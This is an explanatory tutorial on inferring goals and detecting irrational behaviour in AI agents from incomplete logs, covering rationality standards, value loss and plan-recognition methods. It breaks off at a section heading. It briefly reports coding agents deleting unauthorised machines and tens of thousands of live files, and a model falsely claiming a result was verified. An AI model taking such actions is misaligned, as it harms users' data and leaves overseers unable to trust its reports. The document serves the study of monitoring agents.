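# Detecting irrational behaviour in AI agents from partial observation of their actions

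## The observer's problem and the concepts it needs

Goal recognition means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from its actions. The agent may be a person, a robot or a computer program. According to *A Survey on Goal Recognition as Planning* (Meneguzzi and Pereira, 2021), the task requires a set of goals the agent might have, a model of how the environment changes, and a sequence of observations of the agent's behaviour. Detecting irrational behaviour also requires judging whether the agent pursues its goal sensibly. Both tasks get harder when the observer, the person or program that draws conclusions from the record, sees only part of what happened.

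A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands on a developer's computer. Suppose a developer asks one to get a project's tests to pass. The session log shows that the agent deleted a folder called old_data, but not which files it read before that. The observer cannot yet tell whether the deletion was sensible, because they lack more than one kind of information.

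### Three gaps in observation

The obvious gap is in the trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's actions or of the states it passed through. It is missing the entries that would show what the agent had read before the deletion. The deletion was a good move if the agent had just read a colleague's note saying that old_data was obsolete and was breaking the tests, but a gamble if it had read nothing.

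Logs like this are common. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the telemetry documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, lists separate settings for recording commands, tool inputs and tool contents, all off by default. If an administrator turns them on, Claude Code still truncates long content at 60 kilobytes unless the administrator raises the limit. Programs that the agent launches do not inherit the telemetry settings, so the logs also lack anything those programs would have reported about themselves.

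Even a complete list of actions would leave out facts about the environment. Suppose an agent deletes old_data knowing that a server holds a second copy. An observer who does not know about the copy will mistake a harmless deletion for a reckless one.

The remaining gap is in what the agent itself could see. Suppose a colleague on another machine still needed the folder, but nothing on the developer's computer showed this. An observer who opens the log after the colleague complains knows more than the agent did. Better logging can't close this gap, which tends to make agents look worse than they are because the observer judges the choice by facts the agent didn't have.

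Real cases are rarely so clear. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* (September 2026) describes a developer who told a coding agent to work on copies and leave the live files alone. The test environment contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk. The agent cleaned them out as if they were folders and deleted 48,218 live files. (The story rests on one developer's Reddit post, since deleted.) Whether the agent behaved irrationally or was merely unlucky depends largely on whether it had no way to recognise the junctions or failed to check for them. Junctions can be detected, though they are easy to overlook.

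Most of the formal literature allows for only some of the limits on what an observer can see. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) examines two leading methods. Both assume a static, deterministic environment, a fully visible starting state, and observations that may be incomplete but are never wrong, so the observer may miss some actions but knows the environment. Researchers on goal recognition often call an environment "partially observable" when the observer cannot see all of it, whereas researchers on planning usually mean that the agent cannot.

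### Basic terms

The arithmetic is easier for a delivery robot than for a coding agent. The robot is on the ground floor and has a parcel to deliver to the floor above. A trace of its actions one morning might be "called the lift, waited, took the ramp".

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action in each situation, such as "call the lift once, and if it does not come, take the ramp". An observer who has learned the policy can predict what the agent will do next but may still not know its goal. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) distinguishes methods that predict actions in given situations from plan recognition, which aims to identify the end product of those actions.

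A Markov decision process, or MDP, models an environment as states, actions and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The robot's states are the two floors. Calling the lift takes a minute and brings the robot up nine times in ten; otherwise the robot stays on the ground floor. The ramp takes four minutes and always gets the robot up.

A reward is a number attached to what happens at each step. Let delivery earn 10 points and each minute cost 1. The value of an action is then the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. The ramp has a value of 10 − 4 = 6. For the lift, assume the robot keeps calling until it comes. The value *v* satisfies

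*v* = −1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × *v*,

which gives *v* ≈ 8.9. So the lift is the better choice by nearly three points, and an observer who sees the robot roll up the ramp has some reason to wonder.

But the robot may not know that the lift is in service. A belief state is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to the possible states of a world it cannot fully see. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% belief that the lift is dead, calls it once, and gets no answer. A dead lift never answers, and a working one fails to answer one time in ten, so the probability that the lift is dead rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. Calling again is now worth about 5.3 points and the ramp is still worth 6, so the robot is right to take the ramp. An observer who knows that the lift works will see the robot give up almost three points.

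Belief states can also be false. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* relays a user's report from July 2025 about Google's coding agent. A command to create a folder failed, but the agent reportedly carried on as if the folder existed and overwrote all but one of the user's files while trying to move them into it. Moving the files would have been reasonable if the folder had existed.

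A goal is a condition the agent is trying to bring about, such as the parcel being upstairs. The review *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* notes that several researchers advise against using the word "intention", because its definitions differ across fields and even within one, and some include the agent's whole plan. The word is still useful for a goal together with the plan for achieving it. For example, the robot's goal is to get the parcel upstairs, and its intention is to get it there by the ramp.

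Goals also nest. In the review's example, going to the bakery is an action for someone who wants bread and a goal for someone who is opening the front door. Likewise, deleting old_data is a step towards passing tests, and it may also be the goal that explains why the agent changed the folder's permissions a moment earlier. An observer has to decide which level to judge, because whether the behaviour was sensible can depend on the level.

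### Three findings that share one name

*(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) surveyed the field and found no agreed definition of a rational agent. Which standard to use is a separate question, and even after choosing one, people apply the word "irrational" to three quite different findings.

Sometimes the observer knows the assigned goal and sees that the agent's actions serve it badly. OpenAI gives an example in the system card for its GPT-5.6 models. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines. The agent could not find those names where it looked, so it picked three other machines without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working files by force. These actions served the user's goal very badly, but they do not show that the agent was confused. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to overeagerness and to reading instructions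 too permissively. If the agent's working goal had become "clear away three machines", it was pursuing that goal quite efficiently. Behaviour that fails the assigned goal is goal-inconsistent, but whether it is also irrational depends on what the agent was trying to do.

A bad deletion also doesn't have to reflect any choice of goal. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model had tried to set up a temporary directory by redefining the variable that points to the user's home folder, and deleted the home folder instead. Sottiaux calls this an honest mistake.

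More often the observer does not know the goal and has only a list of candidates. Masters and Sardina illustrate this with a kitchen in which the agent may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. An agent that peels potatoes and fills a pan with water is wasting its time if the goal is eggs, but that tells the observer very little, since work towards one goal is usually wasted on the others. Some behaviour, however, is poor whatever the goal, so the observer can find fault with it without knowing which dish the agent is making. Examples are heating the oven, which none of the three dishes needs, and getting out the frying pan, then peeling potatoes, then opening a can of soup.

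This is a strong finding, but it depends on the list of candidate goals. If the list also included roasting a chicken, heating the oven would be a sensible first step. When an action suits no candidate goal, the observer can therefore conclude only that the agent acted irrationally or that the list is missing a goal.

An observer can recognise contradictory choices without a list of candidate goals. Suppose a coding agent, offered software libraries two at a time for the same job, picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. No ranking of the three produces those choices, so no fixed preference explains them. The observer still has to be sure that nothing relevant changed between choices, which is hard to establish from a trace with missing entries. Contradictory choices are also different from behaviour that suits no candidate goal, which can be entirely consistent, as when a delivery robot drives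 in the same circle every morning and never delivers a parcel.

### From plan libraries to planners

Work on these questions began in the late 1970s. *The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978) presented a system called BELIEVER as a psychological theory of how human observers understand the actions of others. For about three decades afterwards, most recognition systems relied on a plan library, a stored collection of the plans an agent might carry out, each tied to a goal. These systems recognised a plan by finding the library entries that matched the observations.

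Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, shows how an observer can use a plan library to interpret an incomplete trace. His example has four plans: going hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. The observer learns that someone got a gun. No plan follows from this alone, because hunting implies getting a gun and not the other way round. But if the observer assumes that the library is complete, the person must be hunting or robbing a bank. The observer then learns that the person also went to a bank. Robbing a bank would explain both facts, but so would hunting and cashing a cheque. Kautz adds the assumption that the person has as few separate plans as possible, which selects robbery. If the observer has independent grounds to rule out robbery, the conclusion is instead that the person is both hunting and cashing a cheque.

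The observer turned two ordinary observations into an accusation by assuming that one plan explained them better than two. Kautz points out that a probabilistic treatment has an advantage here because it can account for some plans being more common than others. For example, far more people own a gun and a bank account than rob banks.

Kautz also restricted the theory to correct plans and to observers with complete knowledge of the domain. The second restriction became the practical obstacle. Even the blocks world, a toy domain of identical blocks and a few actions, has infinitely many possible goals and plans (*Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition*, 2022), so nobody can list them all in advance.

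The alternative was to describe the environment and the actions possible in it, and have a planning program generate plans as needed. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) credits Hong with abandoning plan libraries as early as 2000, but two papers by Ramírez and Geffner, in 2009 and 2010, set the direction of later work. According to *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020), they described plan recognition as planning in reverse, because a recogniser looks for the goal that best explains the observed actions, while a planner looks for actions that reach a given goal. Broadly, a goal becomes more credible the closer the observed actions come to an efficient plan for it.

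This replaces the library with an assumption of rationality, which is awkward for detecting irrational behaviour. Kautz set mistaken plans aside, and the planner-based methods expect agents to be more or less efficient, so both traditions start by assuming that irrational behaviour is absent. Masters and Sardina wrote their paper to relax that assumption.

There is also some evidence that people do not recognise goals this way. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* revisits an experiment by Berkovitz and Parush in which 30 people watched a robot arm move towards one of two objects, along 14 paths that ranged from straight to very curved, and guessed the target as fast as they could. They guessed fastest on the paths that stayed farthest from the wrong object. For one target this was the most efficient path, but for the other it was the least efficient in the experiment.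 None of the planner-based algorithms tested in the paper reproduced the human pattern. The paper proposes that participants learned how the arm tended to move during the experiment and so built up a small plan library of their own. Although this is a conjecture and the task was very simple, it suggests that an observer who has watched an agent before should use that experience.

### Whether the agent minds the observer

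The observer's problem also depends on how the agent behaves towards the observer. In keyhole recognition the agent acts as if unobserved, while in intended recognition it tries to make its goal clear. Kautz credits both terms to Cohen, Perrault and Allen in 1981. Later writers added a deceptive or adversarial setting, in which the agent hides its actions or acts to confuse the observer. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* reports that the vast majority of methods are for the keyhole setting.

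A coding agent moves between settings. It opens files without regard to any audience, then writes a summary meant only to inform the user, and that summary may mislead. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes another case, in which the model updated a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although the model knew this was false. An observer who assumes the agent is equally candid throughout its log will misjudge such a case.

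### The order of the task

The observer's first step depends on whether the agent's goal is known. If the developer's request is on record, the observer knows the goal and can score the deletion of old_data against the other actions the agent could have taken. Without the request, the observer has to infer the goal from whatever actions the log contains before flagging actions that suit no candidate goal or choices that contradict one another.

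Before calling flagged behaviour irrational, the observer has to rule out that the agent had a false belief, or too little time or computing power to find a better plan. Often the log will not be enough for that, and the observer must seek more evidence. An earlier work, *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, describes observers who change the environment beforehand, move to get a better view, or ask the agent what it is doing. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) is therefore wrong to say that all earlier work assumed an observer who could not act to see more. The developer with the missing folder could start by turning on the rest of the logging and running the task again on a copy.

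## Scoring actions when the goal is known

If the log includes the developer's request, the observer knows the goal and can score each action by how well it served that goal. The score depends on the standard of rationality the observer applies.

### Four standards

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi take four standards from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suppose a delivery robot has twelve parcels for twelve rooms, which it could visit in about 479 million orders. The fastest order takes 40 minutes. The robot goes to the nearest remaining room each time and finishes in 44 minutes.

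Perfect rationality requires an agent to maximise expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) with every action. The robot falls short of this standard by four minutes, and almost any real system would fall short too. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) rejected perfect rationality as a foundation for AI because nothing could meet it.

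Calculative rationality requires only that the agent would eventually find the best choice, even if too late to use it. A robot that stood in the lobby for two hours working out the 40-minute route would meet this standard. An essay on the website Edge gives the example of pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car, where a decision isn't much use if it takes more than a few seconds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that Herbert Simon introduced the idea to replace the perfectly rational decision-maker of economics with one whose information and computing power are limited. Such an agent takes the first option that reaches a preset level of satisfaction. If the robot's level is "done within 45 minutes", its route counts as rational. But the observer has to know the level, and if it is low enough, any action counts as rational.

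Bounded optimality is a test of the program that chose the action. An agent passes if no other program running on the same hardware would do better on average. "Nearest room next" may well be the best rule that a small processor can run. Under this standard, a single bad action is weak evidence of irrationality, since even the best available program will sometimes choose badly. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi consider this the best framework of the four, though often hard to attain. It is also very hard to check, because the observer would have to consider every program the machine could run. It is easier to measure how far an action falls short of perfect rationality, then ask whether limited computing power accounts for the shortfall.

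### Best given the facts or best given the beliefs

Perfect rationality is ambiguous because the best action given the facts may differ from the best action given what the agent believed. According to the philosophy blog post *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), both standards are legitimate but serve different purposes. The objective standard identifies the decision an ideal observer would hope for. The subjective standard identifies the wisest decision given the agent's evidence, and departing from it indicates a failure in the agent.

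The objective and subjective standards can rank the same actions in opposite orders. One example is the robot that took the ramp after a working lift failed to answer its first call. Taking the ramp was 2.9 points worse than calling again by the objective standard, but about 0.7 points better by the subjective standard.

Researchers use "perfectly rational" for both a subjective and an objective standard. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi define it by expected utility given the available information, which is the subjective standard. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call an action perfectly rational if it maximises the true value, even when the agent cannot know that value. They defend this objective standard because the training of modern systems is too large and opaque to work out what an agent is capable of, and because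 a measure of behaviour is more informative about the agent's effect on people. The second reason is stronger, since a reckless deletion does the same damage whatever the agent believed. But an objective score alone doesn't show whether the agent's decision-making is faulty, because a bad score can also result from missing information.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the expected loss from each action exactly into the part the agent could have avoided by acting on its own beliefs and the part it could have avoided only by knowing the true state. The study ran the language model gpt-oss-20b through 3,194 decisions in a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. It estimated the model's beliefs about its situation from its internal activations, and its preferences from its choices. When the model had to act without reasoning first,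 the two parts averaged 0.467 and 0.214 respectively. After reasoning, they averaged 0.268 and 0.314, so reasoning brought the model's actions more into line with its beliefs, even though the estimated beliefs became vaguer.

These figures are not very reliable because the inferred preferences predicted only 29% of new actions before reasoning and 45% after, while a random guess among four moves would be right 25% of the time. The method also needs the model's activations, which an ordinary log doesn't contain.

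### Rational value loss

Qian and colleagues built their objective measure for reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards by trial and error. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and then playing perfectly to the end of the task. The rational value loss of the action is

*L*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*°) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *a*° is the best action available in *s*.

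Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking*, a standard test environment, is small enough to calculate by hand how many points a bad move loses. The agent crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, and the squares between those corners are a cliff. Each move scores −1, except that stepping off the cliff scores −100 and puts the agent back at the start. The shortest safe route takes 13 moves, so perfect play scores −13. An agent that first bumps into the wall and then plays perfectly scores −14, a loss of 1. If its first move is off the cliff instead, it scores −113, a loss of 100.

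Suppose the agent walks one row further from the edge than it needs to. This adds two moves, and the whole loss of 2 occurs at the step where the agent climbs to the higher row. Every later step has a loss of zero because it is the best move from the agent's new position. Each mistake therefore counts only once, so the losses can be added up. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) shows that, in general, an agent's expected shortfall against the best policy equals the expected sum of its losses at each step. Qian and colleagues call this sum the expected rational value risk.

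The equality holds on average, but luck also affects any single run. A robot that calls a working lift and gets no response has wasted a minute, but its rational value loss is zero.

Qian and colleagues' measure is local only in that it judges one action at a time. They call their perspective "local and immediate" and write that it doesn't expect a rational agent to anticipate the future, which is misleading because the value of an action already includes all the rewards that follow it.

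### The gap between training and deployment

A developer can usually watch an agent more closely in training than in deployment. Qian and colleagues therefore define a second total, which averages the policy's losses over the states visited in training and uses the training environment's values. The rational risk gap is the absolute difference between the two totals.

The gap has an extrinsic part, due to changes in the environment, and an intrinsic part, due to the learning algorithm. Suppose that in training the Cliff Walking environment replaces one move in ten with a random one. An agent walking along the edge then has a 2.5% chance of falling at each of ten squares, so it loses roughly 25 points per crossing on average. A detour away from the edge loses only 2 points, one for each extra move, so it is well worth taking. If the randomness disappears in deployment and the agent still takes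 the detour, those 2 points are an extrinsic loss. The intrinsic part arises because the algorithm has to generalise from a limited number of episodes, gathered while its own policy was changing.

Qian and colleagues prove an upper limit for each part. With *H* steps in the task, the extrinsic part is at most

*L*ₛ*H* · *W*(starting states) + *H*²*L*ₛ(*L*ₚ + 1) · *W*(transitions).

*W* is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Here it compares training with deployment, first for the agent's starting states and then for the results of its actions. *L*ₛ limits how sharply values can differ between neighbouring states, and *L*ₚ limits how quickly altered transitions can carry the agent into different states.

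The limit on the intrinsic part holds with a chosen probability and has three terms. The first grows with the number of available actions. The second is the Rademacher complexity of the value functions, which measures how well they could fit random noise. The third is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of training episodes grows. The limit on the whole gap is twice the sum of the limits on its two parts.

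These results show which factors matter, but the limits are extremely loose. The theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1 per step, so over 200 steps an agent's expected loss in deployment can't exceed 200. Yet with 5,000 training episodes and 95% confidence, the sampling term alone is about 7,500. The term for the number of actions never shrinks, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the gap closes, even with unlimited training in an unchanged environment. The theory also assumes that values vary smoothly between neighbouring states, which may not hold next to a cliff.

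### Experiments in two small worlds

Qian and colleagues tested the theory on Cliff Walking and Taxi-v3 with a Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural network that learns the values of actions. In Gymnasium's *Taxi*, the agent drives around a 5-by-5 grid, picks up a passenger and drops them at one of four places. For the main comparison, the environment randomised one action in ten during training and none in deployment. Under the theory, a penalty on large network weights should narrow the gap by keeping the value functions simpler. The results below are averages over five runs.

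| Weight penalty | Taxi: gap | Taxi: reward | Cliff Walking: gap | Cliff Walking: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 ± 22.9 | −42.8 | 206.7 ± 26.5 | −96.3 |
| 10⁻³ | 15.1 ± 5.7 | −16.2 | 150.1 ± 18.1 | −43.2 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 17.2 ± 5.7 | −18.1 | 204.5 ± 24.5 | −41.9 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 27.0 ± 25.0 | −13.5 | 167.8 ± 12.8 | −41.7 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 19.3 ± 6.8 | −15.0 | 206.7 ± 46.3 | −41.8 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 16.2 ± 5.6 | −22.2 | 162.7 ± 16.8 | −41.2 |

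The strongest penalty gave the smallest gap in both environments. But the weakest penalty gave the second-smallest gap in both, and in Cliff Walking two of the five strengths made almost no difference. Qian and colleagues write that the experiments agree fully with their hypotheses, but five runs with such wide spreads don't support so strong a claim.

The gap grew as the share of random actions in training increased from 0% to 70%, which is what the theory predicts. An appendix repeats the comparison using the states that an optimal policy would visit. It reports a negative correlation, yet calls the results consistent with the main ones. This may be a slip, but the paper doesn't explain it.

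An irrational agent can still have a small gap. If it loses as heavily in training as in deployment, its gap is zero. Qian and colleagues describe a similar case in a harder version of Cliff Walking, where the agent at first fell off the cliff so often that its episodes ended early and the gap stayed small. An observer looking for irrational behaviour should look at the total loss in deployment.

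Both environments are also small. Cliff Walking has 37 possible states and four actions. Taxi has six actions and 500 states, of which 404 can occur. Qian and colleagues could therefore compute every true value exactly by working backwards from the last step. They acknowledge that this is generally intractable in larger settings. Nobody could do it for a coding agent, whose state includes every file on the machine.

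### What an outside observer can still compute

An outside observer lacks both the true values and the missing steps. Qian and colleagues suggest replacing the true values with learned estimates. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, this shifts the total by at most 2*H*ε. The observer shouldn't take the estimates from the agent, because an agent that always picks the action it rates highest will have a loss of zero by its own estimates, however wrong they are. Values from a separate planner or a simulator avoid this problem.

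The observer can't recover the missing steps but can put limits on them. Suppose an agent took five steps and the observer saw three, with losses of 0, 2 and 0. Suppose also that no single step in this environment can lose more than 3. The two unseen steps lost between 0 and 6 together, so the total lies between 2 and 8. In general, with *m* unseen steps and a maximum loss of *c* at each,

seen losses ≤ total loss ≤ seen losses + *mc*.

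The total would be about 3.3 if the missing steps had the same average as the visible ones. They may not, because logs often omit whole categories of event, such as the contents of the files an agent read.

Uncertain values widen the range further. If each value could be off by 0.5, each seen loss could be off by 1. Losses can't be negative, so the three seen steps contribute between 1 and 5, and the total lies between 1 and 11.

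When steps are missing from the log, the maximum loss per step matters most. In Cliff Walking, the worst possible step, falling off the cliff two moves before the goal, loses 111 points, so a single missing step could turn a total loss of 2 into 113. The observer can often rule out the worst case from the entries on either side of a gap. If the next entry shows the agent one square further along, it didn't fall, because a fall would have sent it back to the start. Likewise, if the folder old_data is intact on both sides of a short gap in a coding agent's log, the observer can usually rule out its deletion during the gap.

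### Losses that pay off later

An agent may also have a high total loss because it is learning. Suppose the delivery robot knows a route worth 6 points and discovers a new corridor, which is equally likely to be worth 8 or 3. Trying the corridor loses half a point on average, so the robot shouldn't try it if only one delivery is left. With twenty left, the robot can keep using the corridor if it is good and abandon it if it isn't, so trying it gains 18.5 points on average. If the corridor turns out to be bad, an observer who scores that delivery alone will still record a loss of 3.

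Many reinforcement learning agents explore by taking random actions. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi warn against interpreting this as irrational, although random behaviour in a human may be a better sign of irrationality. Randomness can also be the best strategy in a game where an opponent could exploit a predictable player. However, Qian and colleagues note that under an earlier set of axioms, by Sunehag and Hutter, agents are irrational if they use ε-greedy exploration, which means taking a random action a fixed share of the time and the best action found so far otherwise.

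The losses from exploration can keep growing even when learning succeeds. *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026) proves that if an agent always keeps some fixed minimum chance of trying every action, its total loss grows in proportion to the number of steps in every nontrivial problem. The paper calls this the "price of coverage", since exploration provides data on actions that the agent would otherwise neglect. The observer should therefore find out whether the agent was still learning and, if possible, score the actions it would take without exploration. In the DQN experiments, the exploration rate started at 100% and fell to 5% over 3,000 episodes, so an early trace would have revealed almost nothing about the agent's judgement.

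Language model agents often explore too little. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple scripted strategies consistently beat language models on interactive search tasks. In one task, models often settled early on a local peak and used most of their remaining queries on nearby points. Scoring each step separately can easily miss this failure to search elsewhere, because each query stays close to the best result so far and so looks sensible on its own.

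*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) proposes comparing the agent's reward with the most it could have earned using the information it had found. If the maximum possible reward is 10, the agent could have earned 7 with the information it found, and it earned 6, then it lost 3 points through poor exploration and 1 through poor use of what it found.

Repeating an action can be useful exploration when results are noisy, but agents also misjudge when to do it. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five language models a fixed number of simulated laboratory tests. Three models used most of their tests on candidates they had already tried. On one dataset, another model trusted single readings too readily, and all five made a worse final choice than a basic script. The three that re-tested too much had run short of new candidates worth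 trying, and giving them a list of untried candidates reduced their re-testing. An observer who saw only their actions might have mistaken the re-testing for excessive caution.

*Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) includes a practical labelling rule for logs without values to compute. A failed command counts as exploratory if it was a reasonable probe and its failure was informative, for instance by showing that a tool was missing. Further attempts along the same ruled-out path, without meaningful change, count as noise. By this rule, a coding agent is exploring when it runs a failing test once to read the error, but usually not when it runs the same test six times without changing anything. The exception is a test that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, because the agent can only find out how often it fails by running it again.

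## Inferring the goal from an incomplete record

If the log doesn't include the developer's request, the observer can't score the deletion of old_data because they don't know why the agent did it. The agent may have been trying to get the tests to pass, free disk space or prepare the project for release. The observer has to judge which of these goals best explains the logged actions.

### The goal recognition problem

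Most recognition methods need the candidate goals, a model of the environment, the observed actions, the agent's starting state and a prior probability for each goal, meaning how likely it was before the observer saw anything. The model must specify the cost, preconditions and effects of every action.

The record lists actions in their true order, but any action may be missing from it. Suppose an agent does *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*. In the terms used in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019), the record *a*, *d* has missing observations. The record *b*, *d*, *h* has missing observations and a noisy one, because the agent never did *h*.

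The observer wants the posterior probability of each goal, which is its probability given the record. By Bayes' rule,

P(goal | record) ∝ P(record | goal) × P(goal).

The last term is the prior. Recognition methods differ mainly in how they estimate P(record | goal), the probability of seeing this record if the agent were pursuing that goal.

### The cost-difference method

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) kept a goal only if one of its optimal plans contained every observed action, so a single wasted step could eliminate every candidate. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) replaced this test with a probability for each goal.

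For each candidate goal, the observer runs a planning program twice. One run finds the cheapest plan that contains all the observed actions in order, at cost *c*₁. The other finds the cheapest plan that does not, at cost *c*₂. The cost difference is Δ = *c*₁ − *c*₂, and

P(record | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)).

Here β is the rationality parameter, which measures how strongly the observer assumes the agent prefers lower-cost plans. When β is zero, the observer assumes the agent ignores cost.

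Suppose the delivery robot's log has a single entry, "took the lift", and the robot may be heading for room A or room B upstairs. Getting to A takes 10 minutes by lift and 12 by ramp. Room B is near the top of the ramp, so it takes 13 minutes by lift and 11 by ramp. The time difference, lift minus ramp, is −2 for A and +2 for B. With β = 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B. If both rooms were equally likely beforehand, these are also the posterior probabilities, since they add up to 1. With β = 0.1, they become 0.55 and 0.45.

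So the same log entry can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on β, which the observer has to choose. The inference also depends on the prior. If the robot visits B ten times as often as A, the probability of A at β = 1 falls from 0.88 to 0.42.

### How the planner fills the gaps

An ordinary planner has no input for observations, so Ramírez and Geffner attach a marker to each observed action. The first observed action switches on its marker, and each later one switches on its own only if the previous marker is on. The planner runs twice, once to reach the goal with the last marker on and once with it off. It can insert any other actions it needs. If the log shows a coding agent writing to a folder that did not exist at the start, every plan that fits the log will include creating the folder.

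When there are several ways to fill a gap, the planner chooses the most efficient one. This is convenient for inferring goals but makes irrational behaviour harder to detect, because the planner fills the gap with efficient actions whatever the agent actually did. An agent that wasted an hour in the gap looks the same as one that went straight to the next logged action.

The planner's second run is meant to detect actions that are more likely under one goal than another. Suppose three rooms lie to the north of an agent that can't move diagonally, but only one is due north. A first step north is on a cheapest path to all three rooms. However, every cheapest path to the room due north begins with that step, while the other two rooms have equally cheap paths that begin differently, so the step favours the room due north. The second cost differs from the cost of the cheapest plan only when every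 cheapest plan contains the observations, as happens here for the room due north. Otherwise, as Masters and Sardina note, the observer can use the cost of the cheapest plan instead.

The method also tolerates inefficient agents. In one example, an agent crosses a grid towards one of six goals by an indirect route that matches no optimal plan for any of them. The 2009 version would have ruled out all six. The newer version ranks three goals as most likely until step 3, two after step 7, and only the correct one after step 11. But this tolerance has limits, because the probability the method assigns to its top-ranked goal can rise as the agent's behaviour gets less rational.

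The formula compares only the best plan that includes the observed action with the best plan that doesn't. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one includes the action, the action should appear about a quarter of the time, but the formula gives it a probability of one half.

Masters and Sardina describe an alternative formula by Vered and colleagues. For each goal, it divides the lowest cost of any plan by the lowest cost of any plan that contains the observations. For the robot, this gives 10/10 for A and 11/13 for B, or 0.54 and 0.46 when scaled to sum to 1. The observer doesn't have to choose β, but can't adjust the formula for an agent known to be unusually careful or careless.

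### Results with good and bad planners

Ramírez and Geffner tested their method on six sets of problems, with 15 problems at each level of observation. In one set, Block Words, the agent stacks six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. The table compares a planner that always finds an optimal plan with a greedy one that stops at the first plan it finds.

| Actions observed | Goals tied for most likely (optimal planner) | True goal among them (optimal planner) | True goal among them (greedy planner) |
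|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 100% | 0% |
| 30% | 3.25 | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 2.23 | 100% | 54% |
| 70% | 1.27 | 100% | 73% |
| 100% | 1.13 | 100% | 73% |

The greedy planner took under a minute per problem, and the optimal one took 20 to 35 minutes. The greedy planner's errors in cost can easily be larger than the differences the method depends on. The greedy planner did much better in the other five sets, and a third planner, which kept improving its plans for up to four minutes, nearly matched the optimal one. These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the traces in four of the six sets, including Block Words, came from agents following optimal plans.

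The method requires a predictable environment, a known starting state and two planner runs per candidate goal. It also cannot discount wrong entries, so if the record contains an action the agent never took, every plan that fits the record must include that action. *Evaluation of Goal Recognition Systems on Unreliable Data and Uninspectable Agents* (2022) cites work by Sohrabi and colleagues showing that wrong entries can be harder for planner-based methods to handle than missing ones. Sohrabi and colleagues address this by letting a plan leave out an observation at a penalty.

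### Landmarks

A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal. For example, a robot delivering a parcel must hold it at some point, whatever route it takes. The observer can therefore work out each goal's landmarks once, then count how many the agent has reached, without running a planner for every new observation.

Pereira and colleagues illustrate this with lettered blocks that an agent may be stacking to spell RED, BED or SAD. At the start, E is on A and D is on B. The record shows the agent lifting E off A and placing it on D. By their count, the agent has reached 6 of the 10 landmarks for RED, 5 of 10 for BED and 5 of 11 for SAD, so RED is the most likely goal. RED and BED both need E on D, but BED also needs B on top, and the record suggests that B is still at the bottom of the pile.

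RED is the right answer, but it leads because entries are missing from the record. In the full plan, the agent had already moved D off B and onto the table. By the time it placed E on D, it was two moves from either word.

Pereira and colleagues partly compensate for missing entries by using the order in which landmarks must occur. If the record shows E on D, the agent must have held E beforehand, so holding E counts as a landmark reached even if nobody saw it. The observer can also keep every goal whose score is within a chosen margin of the best score.

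The paper proposes two refinements. One averages progress over the separate parts of a goal, which gives 0.67 for RED, 0.58 for SAD and 0.54 for BED, and so moves SAD ahead of BED into second place. The other gives more weight to landmarks that few candidate goals share, since a fact that every goal requires doesn't help tell them apart.

With a complete and correct record, the average score never ranks a wrong goal above the true one, though it may tie them. The proof excludes cases where one candidate goal is part of another. For example, if the agent has to pass through room D to reach room G, it will complete the goal "reach D" whether its true goal is D or G. The guarantee also doesn't hold if entries are missing. Wrong entries do no harm if they involve no landmark, but one that does can credit the agent with progress it hasn't made, including landmarks that the observer infers from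 that entry.

The observer's model of the environment may also be faulty. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* adapts landmarks to models in which some preconditions and effects of actions are marked as only possible. The adapted methods did well compared with the originals at most levels of incompleteness.

### Bayesian inverse planning

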